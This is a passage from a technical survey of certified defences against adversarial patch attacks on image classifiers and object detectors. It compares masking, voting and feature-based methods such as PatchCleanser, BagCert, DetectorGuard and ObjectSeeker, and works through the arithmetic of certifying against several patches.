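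In the first case, MRCert issues a certificate if every copy with three masks gets the returned label. In the second case, it needs one mask whose label stays the same when any three more are added, for four masks in total. In the last two cases, it issues no certificate. A certificate guarantees that MRCert would have returned the same label for the clean image, as long as the input contains at most one patch. The label can still be wrong if the classifier misclassifies the clean image.

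To estimate how often this works, Zhou and colleagues count the clean images that the classifier labels correctly under every combination of four masks. For these images, every version with one patch gets the right label and a certificate. This is also the condition under which PatchCURE, a 2024 masking defence by some of PatchCleanser's creators, certifies an image against two patches, so the results double as two-patch recovery figures:

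| Certified accuracy with a 16-pixel / 32-pixel patch | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, one patch | 63.5% / 53.4% | 97.2% / 93.7% | 90.0% / 80.9% |
| Four-mask condition, two patches | 38.7% / 15.6% | 87.4% / 66.7% | 63.3% / 28.2% |

Adding a second patch lowers certified accuracy on ImageNet by 25 points for 16-pixel patches and 38 points for 32-pixel patches. With two 48-pixel patches, PatchCURE could not certify any image. Part of the drop may come from training, because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on image copies with one or two masks, while the certificate tests it on copies with four.

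Zhou and colleagues also sketch a version for up to N patches, counting both those already in the image and those an attacker may add. It applies every combination of N masks to see whether the input looks attacked. If it does, the method looks for one mask that makes the rest of the image pass the same test, then for two, and so on up to N. In place of the four-mask condition, this version requires the right label under all combinations of 2N masks, so the computation grows exactly as it does for PatchCleanser. They leave the formal proof and the implementation to future work, so this version can't yet support a multi-patch guarantee.

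### Ways to cut the count

Using fewer, larger masks is the simplest saving. The step between masks grows, and the formula makes each mask grow with it. This is what happens with 2% patches and a certificate against two of them, which requires four masks at a time:

| Masks in the set | Width of each mask | Combinations to check | Most of the image that four masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 pixels | 82,251 | 33% |
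| 16 | 80 pixels | 3,876 | 51% |
| 9 | 96 pixels | 495 | 73% |
| 4 | 128 pixels | 35 | 100% |

With only four masks, one combination hides the entire image, so certification against two patches is impossible. With one patch, the loss in accuracy is milder. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues cut the time per image from 672 to 79 milliseconds by going from 36 masks to four, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Jacob and colleagues went from 36 masks to 16 and lost at most 2 points of average precision. Sixteen masks therefore seems a sensible starting point for two patches. It reduces computation by a factor of 21, though the accuracy loss will probably be larger than with one patch because four masks would hide half the image.

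PatchCURE saves work by running the network's early layers once and masking the features they produce, instead of masking pixels and rerunning the whole network for every copy. Only the later layers have to run for each combination of masks. MRCert uses the same model, and Zhou and colleagues certified the whole ImageNet validation set with it in 34 hours on a single Nvidia 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds an image, compared with the 200 days estimated above for PatchCleanser against two patches. Reusing features can explain only part of the difference, because their version splits the network halfway and the second half still runs for every combination. A smaller mask set and larger batches could account for the rest.

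In exchange, PatchCURE works only with classifiers whose early features each depend on a small part of the image, whereas PatchCleanser works with any classifier. Without this restriction, the patch would affect every feature before the masks could remove it. A mask must also hide every feature the patch has affected, and these can cover a much larger area than the patch itself. Zhou and colleagues found that several PatchCURE variants cannot handle two patches because the masks would hide every feature. One of these variants, built on the BagNet network, certified no images against two patches of any size.

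Training on masked images lets more images pass the check, though it doesn't lower the number of combinations. PatchCleanser's default training uses Cutout, which blanks out two random 128×128 squares in each image. On CIFAR-10 this raised certified accuracy from 39.4% to 78.8% for a ResNet and from 77.5% to 89.1% for the ViT. On ImageNet the ViT gained less, rising from 59.4% to 62.1%. Saha and colleagues (2023) replaced the random masks with ones chosen to be hard for the classifier. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting model reached 64.9% certified accuracy against a 2% patch on ImageNet. Such training takes more computation and helps mainly with the kinds of masks the model has seen. For two patches, the obvious next step is to train on four masks at a time.

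### CertMask's single round

CertMask, by Lyu and colleagues, drops the second round of masking. It arranges its masks so that at least k of them hide any given patch position. The user chooses k, which is unrelated to the number of patches. CertMask runs the classifier once on each masked copy and, if all the labels agree, returns that label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly k times, it returns that one, because the k copies without the patch should produce it. Otherwise it returns the most common label. With k set to 6, they report a certified accuracy of 75.5% against a 2% patch on ImageNet, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

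CertMask's work grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But CertMask uses many more masks. For a 2% patch, its masks are 48 pixels wide, and the formula in the paper gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 of them. PatchCleanser needs 36 runs on a typical clean image and 666 for a certificate. CertMask's smaller masks hide less of the image, which probably accounts for some of its accuracy advantage.

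A more serious problem is that the proof doesn't show that the vote returns the right label. Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems, which establish when a mask hides a patch, how many masks are needed to hide every position k times, and how close their layout comes to the minimum. But the vote can still fail. Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes the classifier label exactly six of the 1,176 copies "cat" and the other 1,170 "dog". The rule returns "cat" because that label appears exactly six times. Such a patch may be hard to build, but a certificate has to rule it out.

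Correct predictions under every single mask are not enough to prove recovery, even from one patch, whatever the voting rule. Two clean images with different labels can differ only in two patch-sized spots that are too far apart for one mask to hide both. The images are then only two patches apart, so by the 2K limit no defence can have recovery certificates for both against one patch. Yet they still differ under any single mask, so a classifier can label every masked copy of both correctly. PatchCleanser avoids this problem by also testing pairs of masks. One pair hides both spots and makes the images identical, so the classifier can't be right on both and at most one gets a certificate.

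The 75.5% should therefore not be read as a recovery guarantee. If it is the share of images that the classifier gets right under each single mask, it is closer to an alert certificate, and Minority Reports' 74.3% is a fairer comparison than PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

Lyu and colleagues say that the guarantees extend to several patches "provided that they are not spatially dispersed beyond the coverage region". One mask must therefore be able to hide all of them, which amounts to defending against one larger patch. If two patches are too far apart for one mask to hide both, every masked copy still shows at least one of them, and the classifier may not give the right label for any copy. A defender could cover distant patches by using combinations of K masks. One round of masking would then support an alert certificate against K patches, but recovery would still require checking combinations of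 2K masks.

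## Ablation and voting against several patches

Ablation shows the classifier one narrow band or small block of the image and blanks out everything else, whereas masking hides a small part and shows the rest. The classifier labels every band or block separately, each label counts as one vote, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A patch can change only the votes from pieces that contain some of its pixels, so a label with a large enough lead stays the most common whatever the attacker paints.

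Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, turned this idea into a certificate. Earlier smoothing defences classified a large random sample of altered copies, so their guarantees held only with high probability. An image has few enough bands for the classifier to label all of them, so this method, called derandomized smoothing, needs no random sampling and its guarantee is exact.

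### Counting the votes an attacker can reach

Suppose the bands are s pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide. One band starts at every column, and bands that run off the right edge continue on the left. A band overlaps the patch if it starts anywhere from s − 1 columns before the patch's first column to the patch's last column, so m + s − 1 bands overlap the patch wherever it is placed. With square blocks of side s, the same count applies vertically, so an m × m patch overlaps (m + s − 1)² blocks.

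Let Δ be the number of ablations that one patch can touch. In the worst case, an attacker moves all Δ votes from the correct label to a single rival. Each switched vote narrows the lead by two, so no single patch can change the label if its lead is more than 2Δ. A lead of exactly 2Δ can end in a tie, which Levine and Feizi break by a fixed order of the classes.

In Levine and Feizi's version, the classifier votes for every class whose score passes a threshold, so it can cast several votes per band or none. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this raised the best certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, because many bands of a digit image are entirely black and would otherwise produce arbitrary votes. It made little difference on photographs.

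With bands 4 pixels wide, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5×5 patch, compared with 30.3% for the first certified defence, by Chiang and colleagues. On ImageNet the method certified 13.9% of images against a 42×42 patch and classified 44.6% of clean images correctly.

### The margin for K patches

K patches can touch at most KΔ ablations, and nothing in the argument requires those ablations to be next to one another. The label is therefore safe against K patches if its lead is more than

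2KΔ

which is 2K(m + s − 1) for bands and 2K(m + s − 1)² for blocks.

The number of model runs in ablation and voting doesn't depend on the number of patches, K. A 224-pixel-wide image has 224 bands whether the attacker has one patch or ten, while PatchCleanser's certificate needs 666 masked images for one patch and 82,251 for two. More patches do require a larger vote margin for certification.

A label can lead by at most N votes, where N is the number of ablations, so K must be less than N / 2Δ, or equal to it if every tie is broken in that label's favor. Once the patches can reach half the ablations, the attacker can overturn or tie even a unanimous vote.

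ImageNet defences commonly use 224×224 images and bands 19 pixels wide, as in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021). A 32-pixel patch then touches 50 of the 224 bands, so certification requires a lead of more than 100 votes against one patch and more than 200 against two. Three such patches would require a lead of more than 300, and two 48-pixel patches more than 264, so neither case can be certified with only 224 votes. The largest patch size at which certification against two patches is possible without relying on a tie-break is 37 pixels.

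The limit is lower on CIFAR-10. A 5×5 patch touches 8 of the 32 bands in Levine and Feizi's best setting, so two patches touch 16, and an attacker can turn a unanimous vote into a 16–16 tie. Only images of the class that comes first in the tie-breaking order could be certified.

Narrower bands help only a little. Even if each band were a single column, a 32-pixel patch would touch 32 of the 224 bands. Four patches could touch 128, more than half, so certification against them would be impossible. In general, column bands cannot certify against K patches whose combined width is more than half the image.

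Block ablation can in principle tolerate more patches than band ablation, because a small patch touches a much smaller share of the blocks. In a 224×224 image, a certificate against eight 20×20 patches is possible in principle with blocks up to 36 pixels on a side. With 36-pixel blocks, though, the right label would need a lead of more than 48,400 out of 50,176 votes, and each vote would come from a block that shows 2.6% of the image. Blocks also take much longer to classify. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi needed about 28 times as much computing time per image for blocks as for bands.

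### Better classifiers, and a setting that works against two patches

A band 19 pixels wide is an unusual input, and the quality of the votes depends on how well the network classifies it. Salman and colleagues replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can ignore the blank parts of the image. Against a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 18.3% with a ResNet-50 to 38.3% with their largest transformer. Skipping the blank parts also saves time, with the transformer taking 31.5 seconds for a batch of 1,024 images, compared with 149.5 seconds for the ResNet.

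Salman and colleagues then widened the bands at test time from 19 to 37 pixels. Clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, and certified accuracy against the 32-pixel patch barely changed, from 38.3% to 38.2%. The wider bands are a better choice for a defender who expects one patch, but with them the defence can no longer certify anything against two. A 32-pixel patch touches 68 of the wider bands, so two patches can touch 136, which is more than half of the 224.

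They also tried using only every tenth band, which cut the time for the same batch to 3.2 seconds and gave a certified accuracy of 36.9%. This saving does carry over to several patches. The number of votes and the number a patch can affect both shrink about tenfold, so the limit on K stays roughly the same.

### What the two-patch figures are

The clearest measurements come from a voting defence that Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline for their masking method, MRCert. The baseline classifies 19-pixel bands with a vision transformer and follows the lead rule set out above. On ImageNet, they report its ordinary certified accuracy against one patch and its "round-trip" certified accuracy.

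In deployment, a voting defence can measure the lead on any image it receives, even one that already contains a patch. If that lead is more than 2Δ, changing one patch-sized region cannot change the label. Restoring the original pixels is one such change, so the clean image must have the same label. A clean image has a round-trip certificate if it is certified and every one-patch version of it also has a lead of more than 2Δ.

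As with masking, the round-trip condition is the same as the condition for two patches (K = 2). One patch can cut the lead by 2Δ, and the damaged image must still have a lead above 2Δ, so the clean image needs a lead above 4Δ.

Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, introduced this way of measuring. They certify clean images against two independent patches, and Zhou and colleagues say that they applied this method to the voting baseline. Its round-trip results can therefore stand as two-patch results:

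| Attack on a 224×224 image | Bands touched, at most | Lead must exceed | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-pixel patch | 34 | 68 | 50.9% |
| One 32-pixel patch | 50 | 100 | 41.2% |
| Two 16-pixel patches | 68 | 136 | 30.5% |
| Two 32-pixel patches | 100 | 200 | 12.1% |
| Three 16-pixel patches | 102 | 204 | at most 12.1% |
| Two 48-pixel patches | 132 | 264 | 0% |

The row for three patches is deduced from the rule, because an image with a lead above 204 also has a lead above 200. The baseline failed against two 48-pixel patches because, as the last row shows, bands of this width could not have certified any image, however good the classifier.

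Accuracy falls steadily as the required lead in votes grows, whether because the patch is larger or because there are more patches. Two 16-pixel patches touch as many bands as one patch 50 pixels wide, although they cover 1% of the image and the wide patch covers 5%. Each extra patch touches one band for every pixel of its width plus another 18, because bands that only overlap its edges also count. Many small patches are therefore hard for a voting defence to certify against, even when their total area is tiny.

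Masking beat voting in most of the same tests. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues' four-mask condition led by 8.2 percentage points against two 16-pixel patches and by 3.5 against two 32-pixel patches. On ImageNette it led by 6.9 and 9.4 points, respectively. On CIFAR-10 it led by 6 points for 16-pixel patches, but voting was slightly ahead for 32-pixel patches, 28.6% to 28.2%.

On ImageNet the gap is larger still for clean images, of which the voting baseline classified 71.4% correctly, about 10 points fewer than MRCert. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is also a security problem, because a defence that mislabels a clean image may certify the same wrong label on an attacked one. The certificate only guarantees that the label has not changed.

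### More ablations instead of a larger lead

Yatsura and colleagues adapted voting to semantic segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, and their design handles extra patches differently. They cut the image into columns as wide as the patch and divide the columns among a set of ablations, so that each column is visible in exactly one. Each ablation shows several strips spread across the image. An inpainting model fills in the missing parts, and an ordinary segmentation model labels the result. The ablations then vote on each pixel's label.

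A patch overlaps at most two neighbouring columns, so it affects at most two ablations. If all the ablations agree on a pixel, five are enough to certify it against one patch, since three unaffected votes outnumber two corrupted ones. Certifying it against K patches takes 4K + 1 ablations, which is nine for two patches and 33 for eight.

Here the defender can always add votes until the columns run out. But each ablation then shows a smaller share of the image, a ninth for two patches and about 3% for eight, and the inpainting model must fill in the rest. In a small test on ADE20K, a set of photographs with 150 classes, the defence certified 42.0% of pixels as correct against two patches that each covered 0.1% of the image. The same segmentation model reached 46.2% against one patch covering 0.5%, 2.5 times the combined area of the two smaller ones.

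In a note on misuse, Yatsura and colleagues suggest that people could use many sparsely distributed patches to counter certified defences in surveillance systems or autonomous weapons, because such patches make certification harder.

### Combining votes with masks

Voting can also remove a drawback of alert certificates, which is that they allow the defence to raise an alarm whenever an attacker puts a patch in view. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei et al., 2024) runs a slightly modified PatchCleanser alongside a voting defence, returns PatchCleanser's label, and raises an alarm if the two disagree. If both defences have recovery certificates for an image and give it the same label, no patch can change either answer, so the system returns the right label without an alarm. The paper calls this an unwavering certificate.

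On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, 39.5% of images had an unwavering certificate and 63.2% had at least an alert certificate. The argument for the unwavering certificate uses only the definition of recovery, so it holds for K patches if both defences have K-patch certificates. But the combination can't give unwavering certificates to more images than the weaker defence certifies, so with the voting baseline in the table above, at most 30.5% of images could have one against two 16-pixel patches.

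### Voting on features

Running a network on 224 bands repeats a lot of work. A convolutional network computes a grid of local features, each from a limited window of the image called its receptive field. If the receptive fields are small, the features can be used as the votes, and one run of the network produces all of them.

The receptive fields of ordinary networks are too large for this. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) note that a ResNet-50's receptive field is 483×483 pixels, larger than the whole ImageNet input, so a small patch can affect most features. When they attacked this network with a patch covering 3% of the image, the share of wrong local predictions rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and 99.9% of the final predictions were wrong. Part of the damage came from a few corrupted features whose extremely large values dominated the average.

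PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields, finds the cluster of features with abnormally strong evidence for a class, and removes it before adding up the rest. The attacker has to choose between large values that the defence will remove and small ones that have little effect. With K patches, the corrupted features can form K separate clusters, so removing one window no longer removes them all. The paper's main threat model is a single contiguous region, and an appendix covers several patches.

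BagCert, introduced in Metzen and Yatsura's *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), limits a patch's influence more simply. It rounds every local score to 0 or 1 before adding them up, so no feature can count for more than one vote. A network with 7×7 receptive fields certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5×5 patch, with 86% clean accuracy, and took 43 seconds for all 10,000 test images. The tests used single rectangular patches, but the arithmetic for K patches is the same as for blocks, with the receptive field in place of the block.

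A 5×5 patch reaches 11 × 11 = 121 of BagCert's 1,024 local scores on CIFAR-10, so each patch adds 242 votes to the lead needed for certification. Four patches require a lead above 968, and five cannot be certified. The limit rises to six patches with a 5×5-pixel receptive field and falls to one with a 13×13 field.

On ImageNet, a 32-pixel patch can affect roughly 144 of the 3,136 scores in the best-performing BagCert network, which limits certification to about ten patches. But the network certified only 22.9% of images against one patch of that size, and a second would double the lead required. With features this local, the votes are so weak that certification fails long before ten patches.

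BagCert's training method could strengthen these defenses. Its loss function rewards the network for increasing the correct label's lead up to a chosen margin, and a defender who expects several patches could set that margin higher. Metzen and Yatsura found that larger margins generally reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but one of their networks still certified a non-trivial share of images against a single 10×10 patch. Under the lead rule, certifying against that patch requires a lead of 512 votes, compared with 484 for two 5×5 patches, so a useful two-patch result is probably achievable on small images.

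### When patches share votes

The 2KΔ rule assumes the worst about every touched vote. It supposes that all of them were for the right label, and that no two patches touch the same ablation. Metzen and Yatsura also give a tighter check that examines each allowed region separately:

(clean votes for the right label) − (clean votes for the rival) > (number of touched votes)

Clean votes are those from ablations or features that the region doesn't touch. The inequality must hold for every rival label and every region. Using this inequality raised BagCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9% with the same network. CrossCert's analysis relies on the same kind of vote count.

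K patches touch the union of the votes that each patch touches. The defender must check every combination of patch positions, but this requires only additions once the network has produced its votes. With column bands and two 32-pixel patches in a 224-pixel-wide image, there are 18,721 pairs of horizontal positions, which a computer can check almost instantly.

The tighter check doesn't raise the limit on K if the patches can go anywhere, because the attacker can space them so that they share no bands. It helps when the region set keeps them close together or in line. For example, patches stacked vertically touch the same columns, so ten of them affect no more column bands than one does.

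Column smoothing does much worse against wide, short patches. Metzen and Yatsura found that its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to nearly 0% against patches 24 pixels wide and one pixel tall, or 12 wide and two tall, which have no more pixels than a 5×5 patch. BagCert certified at least 40% of images for every patch shape of that area.

The two counts differ widely for the vehicle with eight 20×20 stickers. With 40-pixel bands, each sticker touches 59, so the general rule counts 8 × 59 = 472 touched bands and requires a lead above 944, which is impossible because the image has only 640 bands. But the two rows of stickers line up vertically, and neighbouring stickers are close enough to share bands, so the stickers touch only 209 different bands. That leaves 431 clean bands, which makes a certificate for this exact layout possible in theory.

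It would be a poor certificate, though. Only 30 of the clean bands contain any part of the vehicle, and each of those shows at most a 15-pixel strip at the vehicle's front or rear edge. The other 401 show only background. To reach the required lead of more than 209 clean votes, the classifier would have to answer "vehicle" on at least 180 of those background bands, and it would give the same answers on them if the vehicle were absent.

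The attacker can achieve this with five stickers instead of eight. The five are spaced 25 pixels apart from one end of the vehicle to the other, so they touch every band that contains any part of the vehicle, and they cover about 8% of its surface.

Row bands do slightly better because the stickers leave a clear strip between their rows, so one of the 640 bands, each 40 pixels high, contains no sticker. Against a single patch on MNIST, Levine and Feizi found that row bands did worse than column bands, with a certified accuracy of 45.3% compared with 53.2%.

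Blocks are less likely to touch the stickers, but the vehicle is too small for the blocks that contain it to win the vote. Of the 409,600 possible 40×40 blocks, 38,001 contain some part of the vehicle. The stickers touch 24,662 of these and leave 13,339 clean, most of which show only a sliver of the vehicle and a lot of road. Even if every clean block voted "vehicle" and every background block abstained, the touched blocks would outnumber the clean ones. A vote over the whole image therefore can't certify this vehicle from its own pixels, and a defence would have to look for it in one part of the image at a time.

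## Object detectors certified by masking: ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard

The two main certified defences for object detectors examine parts of the image separately, so detecting a small object doesn't depend on a vote over the whole image. DetectorGuard runs a robust classifier on small windows across the image, and ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary detector on many partly masked copies of it.

### How DetectorGuard decides to raise an alarm

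When Xiang and Mittal designed DetectorGuard in 2021, classifiers with patch certificates existed but detectors with them did not. Turning a certified classifier directly into a detector would have worked badly. The best one at the time lost more than 20 percentage points of clean accuracy on ImageNet, and a detector has to make many correct decisions per image instead of one. DetectorGuard therefore takes its boxes from an ordinary detector and uses the robust classifier only to check for objects that the detector missed:

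1. An ordinary detector such as YOLOv4 returns its boxes.
2. A BagNet, a network whose features each depend on only 33×33 pixels, turns a 416×416 image into a 48×48 grid of features. A window of 8×8 features slides over the grid, and at each stop a classifier scores every object class and "background".
3. DetectorGuard adds up the scores from all the windows that include a given grid cell. If the highest total for any object class passes a threshold, it marks the cell. The marked cells form an "objectness" map, which shows where objects seem to be but not what they are.
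4. Each box from the ordinary detector explains the marked cells inside it, and DetectorGuard erases them. If a dense cluster of marked cells is left over, it raises an alarm. Otherwise it returns the ordinary detector's boxes.

The check runs in only one direction. If the ordinary detector reports a box where the map is empty, DetectorGuard keeps the box, so the robust classifier can miss many objects without harming performance on clean images. On PASCAL VOC, average precision with YOLOv4 fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%, but DetectorGuard raised a false alarm on 4.0% of clean images when the detector's threshold was set for 80% recall.

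The certificate depends on a step called clipping, in which the classifier replaces every negative piece of evidence for a class with zero before summing. A patch can then erase the evidence in the features it reaches, but it can't make those features count against the object. To certify an object, the defender takes one patch position, sets every feature within the patch's reach to zero and recomputes the map. If a cluster remains inside the object's true box, a patch at that position can't hide the whole object without triggering an alarm. Either the ordinary detector reports a box that covers some of the cluster, so part of the object is found, or no box does and DetectorGuard raises an alarm. The object is certified if a cluster remains for every patch position.

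With YOLOv4 and one 32×32 patch, certified recall on PASCAL VOC was 24.6% for far patches, 18.6% for close ones and 7.5% for patches over the object. Xiang and Mittal also used the true labels to simulate a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images. This raised the figures only to 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3%, so the robust classifier limits the result.

### Two patches against DetectorGuard

With clipping, DetectorGuard handles any number of patches the same way. To certify against K patches, the defender sets to zero the features that any of them can reach and checks what is left. Inference doesn't depend on the size or number of patches, so neither the procedure nor its running time changes. DetectorGuard can also use PatchGuard's masking step instead of clipping, but Xiang and Mittal note that this version has only limited robustness to multiple patches.

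They tested the clipping version against two patches on 50 PASCAL VOC images, using the imaginary perfect detector and one in 16 of the possible pairs of patch positions. The third column below comes from their formula, in which a patch p pixels wide affects at most (p + 32)/8 features in each direction, rounded up.

| Attack | Attacked pixels | Features reached, at most | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
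| One 32×32 patch | 1,024 | 64 | 27.3% | 22.4% | 8.7% |
| Two 16×16 patches | 512 | 72 | 27.3% | 19.3% | 5.0% |
| Two 24×24 patches | 1,152 | 98 | 27.3% | 18.6% | 3.1% |
| Two 32×32 patches | 2,048 | 128 | 27.3% | 18.0% | 3.1% |

Certified recall falls as the number of reachable features rises, and the number of attacked pixels predicts it poorly. Two 16×16 patches have half the area of one 32×32 patch but reach more features, because each patch also affects features centred just outside it. Voting defences have the same weakness against many small patches.

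The sample is small. The percentages match a sample of 161 objects, which would mean that the fall from 8.7% to 3.1% is from 14 certified objects to 5. The test checked only one of every 16 pairs of positions, so a full check could lower the two-patch figures but not raise them.

Xiang and Mittal conclude that splitting one patch into two smaller ones helps the attacker only when the patches are over the object. Their far-patch figure supports this, since it is the same for one patch and two. But their close-patch figure falls from 22.4% for one 32×32 patch to 18.6% for two 24×24 patches of similar total area.

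### ObjectSeeker's half-image masks

ObjectSeeker runs an ordinary detector on masked copies of the image and does not use a robust classifier. To make the masks, it draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k evenly spaced horizontal lines across the image. Each line gives two masks, one blanking out each side. This makes 4k masks, or 120 at the default k of 30.

If a line doesn't cross the patch, the whole patch lies on one side of it, so one of the line's two masks removes the patch. This holds for a patch of any size or shape, so the system doesn't need either as an input when it runs. For example, if a sticker is near the front of a car, masking everything up to a line just behind the sticker leaves most of the car visible.

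These masks are much larger than PatchCleanser's and can cover nearly the entire image. A classifier would struggle with that, but a detector only has to find each object in one masked copy, and that copy can differ between objects.

Collecting the boxes from 120 copies produces many duplicates, some of which cover only part of an object. Xiang and colleagues found that precision was very low without a pruning step, which works as follows:

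1. Run the detector on the unmasked image. The boxes it finds are the base boxes.
2. Discard a box from a masked copy if a base box of the same class covers more than 60% of it. This limit is called τ.
3. Group the remaining boxes so that any two boxes go together if one covers at least 90% of the other, and merge each group into one box.
4. Return the base boxes and the merged boxes.

On a clean image, the base boxes absorb almost all the others. The YOLOR detector's average precision on PASCAL VOC fell from 94.3% to 92.9%.

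### The condition for a certificate

Suppose the true box is b, and the detector finds a box m of the right class on a masked copy of the clean image. If the mask hides the patch, that copy is the same with or without the attack, so the detector still finds m. The attacker can only try to get rid of m during pruning. Xiang and colleagues prove that this fails if

(τ|m| − |m \ b|) / |b| > T

where |m \ b| is the area of m that lies outside the true box and T is the share of the object that the output must cover.

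To make ObjectSeeker discard m, the attacker needs a base box that covers more than τ|m| of it. In the worst case, that base box covers all of m outside the object. It must still cover more than τ|m| − |m \ b| of the object, so it satisfies the guarantee in m's place. If ObjectSeeker keeps m, merging can only enlarge it, so the merged box covers at least as much of the object as m did.

To certify an object, the defender checks that every region in the region set has a mask that covers it and leaves a box that meets the condition. One such masked copy per region is enough, without a second round of masks, because the certificate only rules out hiding the object and allows false boxes. For the same reason, K patches require combinations of K masks, while PatchCleanser needs combinations of 2K.

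### How little the default guarantee requires

The main results use T = 0 and τ = 0.6. The condition then requires only that more than 40% of m lie inside the true box, so a tiny box around one headlight of a car would satisfy it.

An attacker can also force the image-sized output that IoA permits. If the detector reports an image-sized "car" on a copy where the patch is still visible, that box contains m, so the grouping step merges it with m into one box that fills the image.

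Results on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, show how easy the default test is. At a confidence threshold where ObjectSeeker found 80% of the objects in clean images, it certified 82.3% of all objects against far patches. Certified recall can exceed clean recall because clean recall requires an IoU above 0.5, while certified recall requires only some overlap.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 may be enough for counting objects or spotting traffic signs, but not for a robot that has to steer around large obstacles. They also averaged certified recall over all values of T, for YOLOR on PASCAL VOC:

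| One 1% patch | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Average over all T | 34.5% | 25.7% | 4.35% |

Even at T = 0, ObjectSeeker does much better than DetectorGuard. DetectorGuard doesn't certify class labels, so a fair comparison uses a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores them too. With the same detector, dataset and patch, this version certified 61.9%, 49.8% and 21.5% for the three positions, and DetectorGuard certified 32.7%, 25.1% and 12.0%.

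When Xiang and colleagues enlarged the patch from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall against far and close patches barely changed, while recall against over-patches dropped steadily. The patch's shape had little effect. For rectangles covering 1% of the image, with width-to-height ratios from 16:1 to 1:16, certified recall against over-patches stayed between 16.8% and 21.3%.

### The two-patch test

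To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues replaced the mask set with all pairs of masks from a smaller set of 40, from ten lines in each direction. They tested this version with two square patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, on 200 PASCAL VOC images.

| YOLOR on PASCAL VOC | Far | Close | Over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% patch, 120 masks, all test images | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Two 0.5% patches, all pairs of 40 masks, 200 images | 51.7% | 24.6% | 5.1% |

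Certified recall falls by about half for close patches and by more than two thirds for patches over the object, although the attacked area is the same. The two rows use different images and numbers of lines, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched, but drops this large probably come mostly from the second patch. Clean average precision was 94.4%, the same as without the defence.

For the two-patch figures, Xiang and colleagues checked only (1/50)² of the pairs of patch positions, or one in 2,500. An object that passed those checks might fail on a pair they skipped, so the figures are upper bounds on what a full check of the same system would certify.

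A full check may be more practical than expected from the number of pairs, because many patch positions are equivalent. Ten lines in each direction divide the image into 11 × 11 cells. Each mask hides a cell completely or leaves it fully visible, so positions where a patch touches the same cells are equivalent. On an image of ordinary proportions, a square patch covering 0.5% of the image is about 7% of the image's width and a cell is about 9%, so the patch touches at most two neighbouring columns and two neighbouring rows of cells.

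Every position therefore falls within one of 10 × 10 = 100 blocks of four cells. For two patches anywhere in the image, the defender needs to check only 5,050 combinations of blocks instead of more than 10^11 pairs of positions. For each combination, the defender searches through boxes that the detector has already found. If the positions Xiang and colleagues sampled were evenly spread, about seven pixels apart, they may have covered all of these blocks, and the upper bounds may be close to the exact figures.

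### Any number of patches leaves one rectangle

Each half-image mask removes everything to the left or right of a vertical line, or above or below a horizontal one. When several masks are combined, only the one that reaches furthest from each side matters, so whatever remains is a single axis-aligned rectangle, and at most four masks are needed to produce it.

The masks for four patches are therefore the masks for eight patches or 800. With k lines, there are (k + 2)(k + 1)/2 ways to choose where the rectangle starts and ends horizontally, and as many vertically. The table counts the different images that the detector must process, including the unmasked one:

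| Patches (K) | 10 lines each way | 30 lines each way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 121 |
| 2 | 531 | 4,591 |
| 3 | 2,331 | 56,791 |
| 4 or more | 4,356 | 246,016 |

Xiang and colleagues ran the one-patch version with ten lines in 39.6 milliseconds per image, using 640-pixel images and eight graphics cards. If time grows in proportion to the number of masked images, two patches would take about half a second and three or more about four seconds. With 30 lines, four or more patches would take about four minutes. That would be too slow for a car's camera but not for searching stored footage, which is one of the uses they propose for ObjectSeeker.

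For K of four or more, certification depends only on whether the detector recognises the object from a rectangle that contains no attacked pixels. A rectangle is good for an object if it yields a box that meets the condition for a certificate. The attacker defeats the certificate by placing patches that together touch every good rectangle.

This gives a simple way to prove robustness without checking every patch position. If an object has K + 1 good rectangles, spaced so that no patch can touch two of them, K patches must leave at least one untouched, so the object is certified against K patches anywhere in the image. The test is sufficient but not necessary, since overlapping good rectangles can also make an object safe.

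Patches are much easier to handle, in any number, when they are far from the object, meaning more than 10% of the image away. With ten or more lines in each direction, neighboring lines are at most about 9% of the image apart, so each side of the object has a line or an image border within that 10% margin. Together these enclose the object in a rectangle that no far patch can enter.

If the detector finds the object in that one crop, the certificate holds even against an attacker who controls everything outside the margin. Certified recall against far patches therefore eventually stops falling as K grows, though Xiang and colleagues report it only for one and two patches. The detector must still be confident about the crop. For YOLOR on PASCAL VOC, a box from a masked copy counts only if its confidence is at least 0.8.

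### The vehicle with eight stickers

In the running example, eight 20×20 stickers sit in two rows on a vehicle 200 pixels wide and 120 tall, in a 640×640 image. With 30 lines in each direction, the lines are 21 pixels apart. The band between the rows of stickers is 40 pixels tall, too short for two 21-pixel steps, so the largest rectangle that fits inside it keeps a strip only 21 pixels tall. In one of the 21 possible vertical alignments, no such rectangle fits.

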